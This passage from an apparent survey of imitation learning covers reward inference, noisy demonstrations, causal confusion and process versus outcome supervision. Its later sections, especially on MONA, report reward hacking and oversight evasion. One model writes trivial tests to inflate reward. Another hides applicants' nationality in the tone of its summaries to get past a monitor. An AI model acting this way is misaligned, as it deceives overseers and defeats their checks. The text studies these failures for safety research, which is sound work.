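The problem with the discount factor comes from potential shaping, whose gains and losses cancel only at the right γ. Suppose Φ is 1,000 for square B and zero elsewhere, and a program assumes γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B then adds 900 to the rabbit's reward, and moving back subtracts 900 after discounting, so the program can't distinguish this reward from the original. But if the rabbit's discount factor is really 0.89, moving back subtracts only 890, and each round trip adds 10, as much as the carrot. Under this reward, going back and forth between A and B would be worth more than eating.

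In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, and show that such an error can lead to a difference of at least 0.5. An error about where actions lead can have the same effect. The result for γ contradicts the expectation in their first paper that small errors would produce roughly correct rewards.

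Small errors in measuring behaviour can be just as harmful. With β = 1, a rabbit that gains 0.01 from turning right instead of left turns right 50.25% of the time, and one that loses 0.01 does so 49.75% of the time. The rabbits prefer opposite turns, but an observer who is off by half a percentage point will confuse them. The example also shows a weakness in Hong and colleagues' bound, which Skalse and Abate criticise. The two rewards are only 0.02 apart, so a small distance between the true reward and the estimate doesn't guarantee that similar behaviour is best under both.

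The two sets of results concern different problems. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, whereas Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, including ones with enormous shaping terms that few programs would select in practice. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward remains a candidate. A better model of people will probably bring a better estimate of the reward for a task with a few known features, but this isn't guaranteed for something as open-ended as a person's values.

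### Using rankings

A person who can't do a task well can often still tell which of two attempts was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) use this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give higher total rewards to the better ones. If R(i) is the network's total reward for demonstration i, the predicted probability that j is better than i is

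exp R(j) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j))

and training makes the given rankings as probable as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the learned reward.

Suppose three recorded trips across a city took 20, 16 and 14 minutes, and someone ranks them from worst to best. Feature matching would aim for the average, 16.7 minutes. A reward that fits the ranking increases as trips get shorter, so an 11-minute trip would score higher than any of the recorded ones. T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. It still worked when the rankings contained some errors. It could also do without a person to rank the demonstrations, because recordings of a learner gradually improving can be ranked approximately by when they were made.

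Rankings also address part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A reward and its opposite fit the same behaviour, but they rank the trips in opposite orders, so the ranking rules one of them out. This relies on the normative assumption that the judge's ranking reflects what people want. Extrapolating beyond the demonstrations is still risky. If the faster drivers also went through more amber lights, the network might learn to reward that, and a policy that went through more of them than any demonstrator did would be dangerous.

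### Errors in worked solutions

Written solutions contain mistakes too, and how much they matter depends on whether later steps use them. If the writer of the cookie solution puts 12 × 8 = 86 by mistake but still divides 96 by 16, the mistake doesn't affect the answer. If they divide 86 by 16, the answer is wrong.

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared these two kinds of error. They generated correct reasoning traces with programs that solve arithmetic problems and print each step. To create local errors, which they call static noise, they changed digits or deleted lines after a trace was complete. To create spreading errors, or dynamic noise, they changed numbers while the program was running, so later steps used the wrong values. They then fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small language model, on 20,000 examples of each task.

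Local errors did little damage. The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits with perfect accuracy even when 70% of the digits in every training trace were wrong, and failed only when 90% were. Models trained on answers alone were much more fragile, and their accuracy fell steadily to zero as the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%.

Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model can check several earlier steps instead of relying on any one of them. The frequency of each digit may also explain part of the result. If a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, then at 70% corruption the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one only about 8%. A model that picks the most probable digit will be right, just as the clone of the stumbling rabbits was. At 90% corruption, all ten digits are equally common, so the model can't learn which one is right.

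Missing lines could reduce accuracy more than wrong digits. Accuracy on addition fell to 60% when three-quarters of the lines were deleted from every trace, but was 91% when all the lines were deleted and only the answer remained. A consistent format with no steps was easier to learn from than traces that each left out different steps.

Finding the median of a list was more sensitive to heavy corruption. Most errors were on lists of even length, where the model has to average the two middle numbers instead of copying one.

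Errors that spread to later steps did more harm than local errors, even at lower rates, because everything after the first mistake becomes unreliable. Havrilla and Iyer therefore recommend that people who clean training data focus on removing solutions with these errors. Models that saw flawed traces only as examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning, were more easily misled, even by local errors.

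Human solutions probably contain many errors that spread, since a person who writes down a wrong number will usually use it in later steps. People's errors are also less random than arbitrary digit changes. If a hundred pupils each change different digits by accident, the correct digit remains the most common in each position. But if they all subtract the smaller digit from the larger, even when the smaller digit is on top, the wrong digit becomes the most common, and a model trained on their work will learn the faulty method.

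## When demonstrations leave things out

Even flawless demonstrations are incomplete. Some situations never come up during recording, and the recordings omit much of what the demonstrator knew, tried and thought. More recordings of the same kind rarely fill these gaps.

### Situations nobody showed

Suppose an engineer records drivers during one summer and trains a neural network to imitate them. One of the network's inputs measures ice on the road, and it is zero in every recording. The network multiplies each input by a weight, and training doesn't change a weight whose input is always zero. The weight for ice therefore keeps its random starting value, which will affect how the car steers on the first icy morning.

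An inferred reward can also be wrong about features missing from the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts each feature's weight until the model's paths contain as much of that feature, on average, as the demonstrators' paths. If none of the roads had ice, both amounts are zero and the weight for ice never changes. If that weight started at zero, the program treats ice as harmless and can plan a fast route over a frozen bridge.

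Inverse reinforcement learning works better with options the demonstrator turned down, such as the rabbit's route through the hazard, and with new combinations of familiar features, such as the 14-minute route. It can't learn from options the demonstrator never had.

An engineer can find some of the gaps in advance by training several policies that fit the recordings equally well, looking for situations where they choose different actions, and asking the demonstrator about those situations. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) do this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with policies that rely on different inputs. This method doesn't reveal every gap, though. If every candidate reward gives ice a weight of zero, they will all score the frozen bridge as safe. De Haan and colleagues also point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained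 learner gets into.

### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" is mainly about learners that do worse because they have more information. In one example, two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the one with the covered dashboard can drive. The other has learned to brake when it sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

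Training favours the light because it predicts the driver's braking in almost every frame. Suppose the driver brakes once in every 200 frames of video and holds the pedal down for 20 frames, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the one just after it ends, which makes it 99% accurate. A rule that looks for pedestrians will probably score lower, because pedestrians are hard to spot and drivers also brake for other reasons. But once the clone is driving, the light comes on only if the clone brakes, and the clone brakes only if the light is already on, so it never brakes.

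This error is called causal confusion. The clone treats the light, which is an effect of braking, as a cause of it. Testing the clone on recordings left out of its training won't reveal the error, because the light predicts the driver's braking just as well in those recordings.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by letting the clone see the previous action. Clones with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the clone that could see the previous action predicted the demonstrator's moves better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a car in the video game GTA V, in which one policy could see the car's recent path and the other couldn't.

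| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

To find which inputs cause the demonstrator's actions, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random subset in each training example. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets, too many to try them all. Instead, they run the policy with a few dozen subsets, record the total reward of each run, and use linear regression to estimate whether each input raises or lowers the reward. Alternatively, they ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, and favour the subsets whose actions match the answers.

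On Hopper and MountainCar, another standard control task, the trial runs identified the right inputs after tens of episodes. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Asking the demonstrator also identified the right inputs on both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, trial runs still helped but asking the demonstrator didn't. Trial runs are therefore the more dependable method, but they need a reward, which imitation learning is supposed to do without, although a single total per run is enough.

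Learning a reward instead of copying actions doesn't avoid causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned rewards were based on the wrong causes, even with many human comparisons between trajectories.

### When the demonstrator knows more

The network that relied on the brake light could have learned the right rule, because the pedestrian was in the picture. But sometimes the record leaves out the reason for an action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) puts both problems in one framework by treating the event that makes the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

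Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a minimal example of this problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize. The recordings include the choice and the result, but not what the demonstrator knew. A model trained on them learns that opening a box always produces a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it can only guess, and it will find the frog half the time. Yet it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, because it treats its own guess as if it were the demonstrator's informed choice.

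Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. Someone watching the demonstrator should update their beliefs about θ by the rule

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), appears because the demonstrator's choice depends on θ. An agent that chooses without knowing θ has to leave this factor out, because its own action is not evidence about θ. It can still learn about θ from the results of that action.

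Ortega and colleagues also simulate a row of five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model trained on this demonstrator might start by playing machine 3 and lose. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is one of the bad ones. But the demonstrator would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. If the model treats its own play as the demonstrator's, it therefore assigns machine 3 twice the probability of being the best that it assigns to any other machine. That probability rises from 20% to 33%, when the loss should have lowered it to about 8%. Each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds again, so the probability keeps rising as the model loses.

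The model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 plays each. With the correct rule, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 plays. In the settings where cloning failed, the clone kept repeating its first choice, and was right in one run out of five. A slight change in the reliability of the demonstrator or the feedback could turn success into complete failure. Cloning worked in a wider range of settings when the demonstrator made more mistakes. This fits the update rule, because a careless demonstrator's choices are weaker evidence about which machine is best, so a clone that mistakes its own choices for the demonstrator's is misled less.

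Engineers who build driving systems have often seen this behaviour, which they call latching. A car that remembers its recent actions tends to keep steering or braking as it did a moment ago. Swamy and colleagues reproduced the problem with simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the demonstrator. Remembering the last five steps should have helped the learner work out the speed, but it made cloning worse. It didn't do the same damage to DAgger.

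An on-policy learner can provably match the demonstrator's average reward eventually, provided that the hidden fact becomes clear over time and the learner can recover from early mistakes. Cloning has no such guarantee, and a wrong first guess may keep lowering a clone's reward until the run ends. If the observations contain no information about the hidden fact, no method helps.

Ortega and colleagues propose fixing this with DAgger-style corrections from a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact. Such corrections usually matter less as the clone gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but when information is hidden, even a perfect predictor needs them. Recordings alone can't supply them, because once the learner departs from the recorded action, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a case where the hidden fact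 was different. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning to act from such recordings an open problem, and thought it would require assumptions about what was hidden.

A language model is in a similar position whenever it continues its own text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. People who write about a menu have usually seen it, and the model treats its own "cheeseburgers" as if one of those people had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear, and more when the conversation is ambiguous.

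### Facts the writer knew

Fine-tuning can cause a related problem. Someone who writes "Hubbard County" as the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" knows the answer or has looked it up. A model that doesn't know the answer is still trained to write it confidently. Several researchers suspected that this training teaches models to assert things without knowing whether they are true.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They sampled 170 answers to each question and counted the fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did no harm if training stopped early, when the model had learned few of them.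 If training continued until the model had memorised the whole set, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. In a version trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% at the end of training.

The damage extended to types of question that weren't in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know":

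| Half of the training facts unknown; training stopped early | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The second model gave fewer correct answers but also far fewer wrong ones. Longer training didn't reduce its accuracy on the questions it did answer.

Two years later, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. As the models learned new facts, their accuracy on familiar questions outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. It stayed level when the training set contained only familiar facts.

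But the follow-up casts doubt on the idea that the model is copying a habit. If it were just learning to answer regardless, the subject of the new facts shouldn't matter. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on familiar questions by 39 points, compared with no more than 4 for places with random codes. With 10,000 facts, partly scrambled names caused intermediate losses. The likely explanation is interference between similar memories. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece.

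This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting. But Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, so their result doesn't show how models respond to questions they could never answer. The training examples seem to matter for those questions. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues in which fine-tuned models gave unfamiliar questions the same kind of response that unfamiliar questions had in their training data.

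The two problems need different remedies. To limit forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues first fine-tune the model briefly on familiar facts and save a copy. They then continue training with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. This reduced the loss from forgetting from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The method doesn't teach a model to admit that it doesn't know something. Labelling unknown facts "I don't know" does teach this, but someone first has to find out what the model knows.

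### Dead ends

A published solution also leaves out the attempts that failed. In Countdown, a player combines numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) follows a search program as it tries to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The program starts with 2 × 5 = 10, but it still has to use the 3, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads only to 11 and 1. Then it finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10, the only two steps a clean solution would contain.

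A clone trained on clean solutions has to pick 2 + 3 as its first move. The writer could do that because they had already finished searching, so this is another case where the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't. The difficulty grows quickly with more numbers. Four numbers allow 24 first moves (six pairs times four operations), then 12 second moves and 4 third moves, which makes 1,152 sequences. The training data also contains no examples of anyone turning back after a bad start.

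Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, compared training on written-out searches with training on solutions alone. They used 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers, and wrote out each search as text, including the backtracking. Only about 57% of these searches reached the target. They trained one small language model on the searches, including the failures, and another of the same design on clean, optimal solutions to all 500,000 problems. After the same number of training updates, the model trained on searches solved 51% of new problems and the model trained on clean solutions solved 26%.

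The model trained on searches had seen fewer correct solutions, but the test favored it. A problem counted as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the output, so this model could try many combinations, while the model trained on clean solutions had learned to write only one solution. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from choosing better moves and how much from having more chances. Either way, the model trained on searches had learned to recover from a bad start, which a model can't learn from examples without mistakes.

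At this stage, the model still did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had copied. It also had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per search. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further by rewarding correct answers, and it solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original programs could solve. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) combines the two kinds of record by replacing one step of an unsuccessful search with a step from the correct solution, then letting the model continue from there.

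These traces all came from programs, which can print every step they take. People seldom write down their dead ends, and nobody can reconstruct those from the finished solution. Researchers could ask people what they were thinking, but psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust the answers.

### Thoughts people can't report

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this account, when people explain why they did something, they infer a plausible cause from general ideas about what makes people act. These explanations are correct only when the inferred cause happens to be the real one.

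In one experiment, people who feared snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up at a slide that came before an electric shock, but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats. Yet when asked, they didn't report being any less afraid of snakes. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result, then claimed to have held the new opinion all along.

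*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the review of this evidence selective and incomplete, and argued that the findings didn't hold up after accounting for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest how participants are supposed to respond.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, agreed that people often give inaccurate explanations of their behaviour, but attributed this to the questions they are asked. In their model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, and thinking aloud puts this into words. Thinking aloud may slow the person's thinking but doesn't change it. If an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, such as the cause of a feeling, the person has to infer an answer. People also have to infer an answer when asked for a general account of how they did a long series of tasks.

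If a solver only says yes when asked whether they used subgoals, that is weak evidence, because they could say so without remembering anything about the solution. It is stronger evidence if they name a particular subgoal that fits the problem and the rest of their work, because that would be hard to explain if they didn't remember it.

The two positions are largely compatible. Someone playing Countdown can usually report having tried 2 × 5, but may not know why it came to mind first. Ericsson and Simon also note that as people practise a task, it becomes automatic and they can report fewer of the intermediate steps. The most skilled demonstrators may therefore be the least able to explain how they do it. Written solutions raise a further problem, because people usually explain their reasoning afterwards, for a reader. A line like "we notice that the two terms cancel" may describe how the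 author found the step, or it may be a justification added later.

Thinking aloud is better evidence, but for decades it was too laborious to collect on a large scale. Wurgaft and colleagues had participants think aloud while playing the Game of 24, and estimate that coding all 4,947 usable attempts by hand would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the two human coders less than they agreed with each other. The participants solved 49% of the problems, while people who weren't asked to speak solved 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

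The transcripts include the dead ends that clean solutions leave out. Participants tried more operations on the problems they failed than on those they solved. But only 9% of the attempts included a subgoal, such as "Can I make 12?", and 58% of participants never mentioned one. People may rarely work backwards from the target, or they may do it too quickly to put into words. Either way, a model trained on these transcripts would learn to write subgoals about as rarely as the participants voiced them.

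## The argument for learning the process rather than the answer

In a 2022 post called "Supervise process, not outcomes", Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued against relying on rewarding a model for right answers however it reaches them. An engineer might prefer that approach to using records of human problem-solving, which contain mistakes and leave a lot out. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave most of the credit for the post's ideas to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Christiano's 2014 essay "Approval-directed agents" had already proposed machines that do what a person would approve of, instead of pursuing a result.

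### A spectrum with two ends

Process supervision trains a system on the steps it takes, while outcome supervision trains it only on the final result. Many systems mix the two, so Ought treats them as ends of a spectrum. For example, engineers building a program that answers questions by searching the web could use pure outcome supervision, training one neural network to turn questions into answers and keeping any change that improves the answers. At the process end, they would train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarise them, using human demonstrations or feedback for each task. WebGPT, an OpenAI system, falls in between because it works in steps but learns which queries to write from ratings of its final answers.

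Dividing a system into parts isn't enough to make it process-based. MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusts all its components together to increase reward, so that component need not represent the game in a way a person could follow.

For language models, process supervision takes three forms:

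- People can demonstrate steps. Someone writes out the working for the cookie problem, and the model learns to predict each line. This is behavioural cloning.
- People can judge steps. The model writes its own solution and someone marks each line. The marks usually train a second network, called a process reward model, to predict how a person would mark new lines. Engineers can use it to pick the best of many solutions without changing the model that wrote them.
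- Engineers can reward steps. Reinforcement learning then changes the model itself, so that it writes more of the lines that earn good marks.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the formal definitions. An outcome reward model takes a problem q and a complete solution x, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right:

p = ORM(q, x)

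A process reward model makes a separate estimate for each step xₜ, given the steps before it:

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

The case for process supervision needs four premises:

1. For many important problems, nobody can check the result in time, or a system can score well on the measure without doing what people want.
2. People can demonstrate or judge good steps on those problems.
3. A model trained on good steps will take good steps on new problems.
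4. Such a model will be capable enough for people to use it in place of one trained on results.

Stuhlmüller and Byun were confident about the first and openly unsure about the last.

### Results that nobody can check

Ought's examples of hard-to-check problems include forecasting a vaccine's long-term effects, setting policy and planning an institution's future. Developers can't train a model on the outcome of a 30-year forecast until 30 years have passed. Other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, produce results almost at once. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that if developers train AI only on results, it will become good at persuasion long before it becomes good at policy.

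Some results are easy to measure only in ways that are also easy to game. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that learns to maximise its users' reported satisfaction, and so might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Ought expects such problems to get worse as systems improve, because corrupting a sensor or an institution may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the job.

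For a lot of useful work, though, the premise is false. Engineers can easily measure a chip layout's power use and area, but judging how someone designed it takes deep expertise. Programs can run code against tests or check a formal proof. Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process supervision elsewhere. The argument therefore applies only to problems without such a measure, which excludes the school mathematics used in most of the experiments.

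### Can people supply the steps?

Ought describes a procedure for answering a question such as whether iron supplements would help someone: clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one tested similar people and was a randomised trial, discard the weak ones, and summarise the rest. Each step is short enough for a person to demonstrate or judge without waiting to see whether the supplements work, and the hope is that longer tasks can be broken down in the same way. Ought built a research assistant, Elicit, on this plan.

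People judging a solution step by step can fail to recognize a good step. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder, and they understood how good it was only after the game. A person approving each move would have rejected it.

Other steps make sense only to someone who has followed the whole project. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but a judge who hasn't been working on the design can't tell. For training to favour it, the judge must also prefer it to thousands of similar-sounding emails that would achieve nothing. Byrnes thinks the judge would end up redoing much of the project.

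A series of acceptable steps may also fail to solve the problem. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at first had people label alternative next steps in a mathematics solution, then continued the solution from a step those people had approved. Solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable steps that made little progress.

One reply is that judging a plan is easier than inventing it, and judges can ask the AI to explain its proposal or commission a research team to study it. This widens the range of steps people can approve, but it adds work to a method that already requires a lot of human labour. Uesato and colleagues point out that a final answer to a school problem takes 1 to 4 tokens, while a written solution takes hundreds. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels on about 100,000 solutions, and they accepted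 only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

Later researchers automated the labelling. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method that has a model continue from a given step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step might score 0.75. This avoids hand labelling, but it needs a checkable answer, so it can't help with the problems that motivated the argument. LeanPRM takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language. These labels don't depend on a final answer, but few policy questions can be stated in Lean.

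### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language, using the GSM8K arithmetic problems and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version to imitate the human-written solutions. They gave another version only five of these solutions, as examples in its prompt, then had it write its own and trained it on those that reached the right answer.

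The researchers separately counted solutions with a wrong final answer and solutions with the right final answer but a faulty step. Human raters checked for faulty steps in solutions to 200 problems per model. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Trained on | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
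|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, but the model trained on answers reasoned worse. In one problem, someone uses six face masks a day, and the model had to find how many they use in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the correct answer, 12.

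The figures for faulty steps are rough. The 19.8% entry, for example, falls to 7.9% if both raters have to agree that a step is wrong and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. Still, the pattern is the same with a majority vote and with a reward model.

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its judgements of individual steps matched human judgements 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, so the network learned to do that instead. When they used this model's scores as the reward, rather than a direct check on the answer, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

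This suggests that outcome supervision can teach good steps, at least in arithmetic, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other domains. For example, an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating its users.

The results are less informative about unfamiliar problems. On harder pre-algebra questions, these models all got 60 to 70% of answers wrong, with no clear pattern by type of training. Lightman and colleagues did find that step judgements carry over to new exams in physics, chemistry and mathematics. But according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems.

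### Step rewards can still reward cheating

Even if people judge every step, ordinary reinforcement learning optimises the total reward over a run, so a model can learn to take an innocent-looking step because it makes cheating easier later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove this incentive, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

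r(s, a) + expected discounted rewards from all later steps

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

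In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the problem. Suppose the judge scores thorough tests and trivial tests equally, at 0.9, and the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the judge's score to the pass rate, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the judge's score alone, so it doesn't reward trivial tests more than thorough ones.

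With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write easy tests and earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a hidden set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalty but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. They presented a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but described an English teacher's identical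 finances as needing "careful consideration". The model trained with MONA scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval score, the hidden signal came back. They therefore rule out calculating step labels from outcomes, as Math-Shepherd does.

MONA doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A model can also flatter its overseer in one reply. The researchers designed the language-model experiments, which had only two steps each, to make multi-step cheating possible. The results therefore show that MONA can work, but not how often real systems would need it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current models, which they think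 engineers can still monitor and correct.

### Where the ability comes from

Byrnes accepts that this kind of training can't reinforce a model for acquiring money or influence, because no training signal depends on what the model's actions do in the world. But he doubts that it makes the model's thinking safe. He analyses a version of the proposal that he learned from the AI researcher Holden Karnofsky, in which a system may think out of sight for hours before it prints a proposed step. People judge only the printed step, and Byrnes calls it a hope and not a plan that the step reflects the thinking behind it.

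Byrnes's objection depends on how the system learned to propose good steps. If nearly all its ability comes from imitating human writing, he would expect it to plan in recognisably human ways, and people don't typically plan coups against humanity. In that case the imitation makes the system safe, and judging its steps adds little. He also doubts that imitation alone can produce an AI powerful enough to transform society.

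If the ability comes from reinforcement learning on long stretches of hidden thinking, he expects the system to develop its own goals and the skill to plan for them. To predict what a judge will approve, it has to think about the future, and so it may come to care about it. Step-by-step training wouldn't remove such preferences as long as they helped the system win the next judge's approval. They might become visible only in a situation unlike any in training, when it could be too late to correct them.

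He would worry less about short stretches of hidden thinking, but he doubts that a system limited to them could do much useful work. Ought is more hopeful, and plans to limit the hidden computation in each component and give each one a job that people understand. Neither position has been tested directly, and both depend on whether written steps reflect a model's actual computation.

### Does it cost performance?

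Developers may refuse to use a safer method if it performs worse, a drawback researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues reported that process supervision, the safer method, performed better than supervising only the final answer. They had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The researchers trained the process reward model on about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gave that each step was correct, so a three-step solution with probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.95 would score about 0.56.

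The researchers then had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and counted how often the top-scoring one had the right answer. With the process reward model, this was 78.2%. It beat both a majority vote and an outcome reward model that had learned from about ten times as many solutions, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. The comparison on 234 questions from recent exams, choosing among 100 solutions, looked like this:

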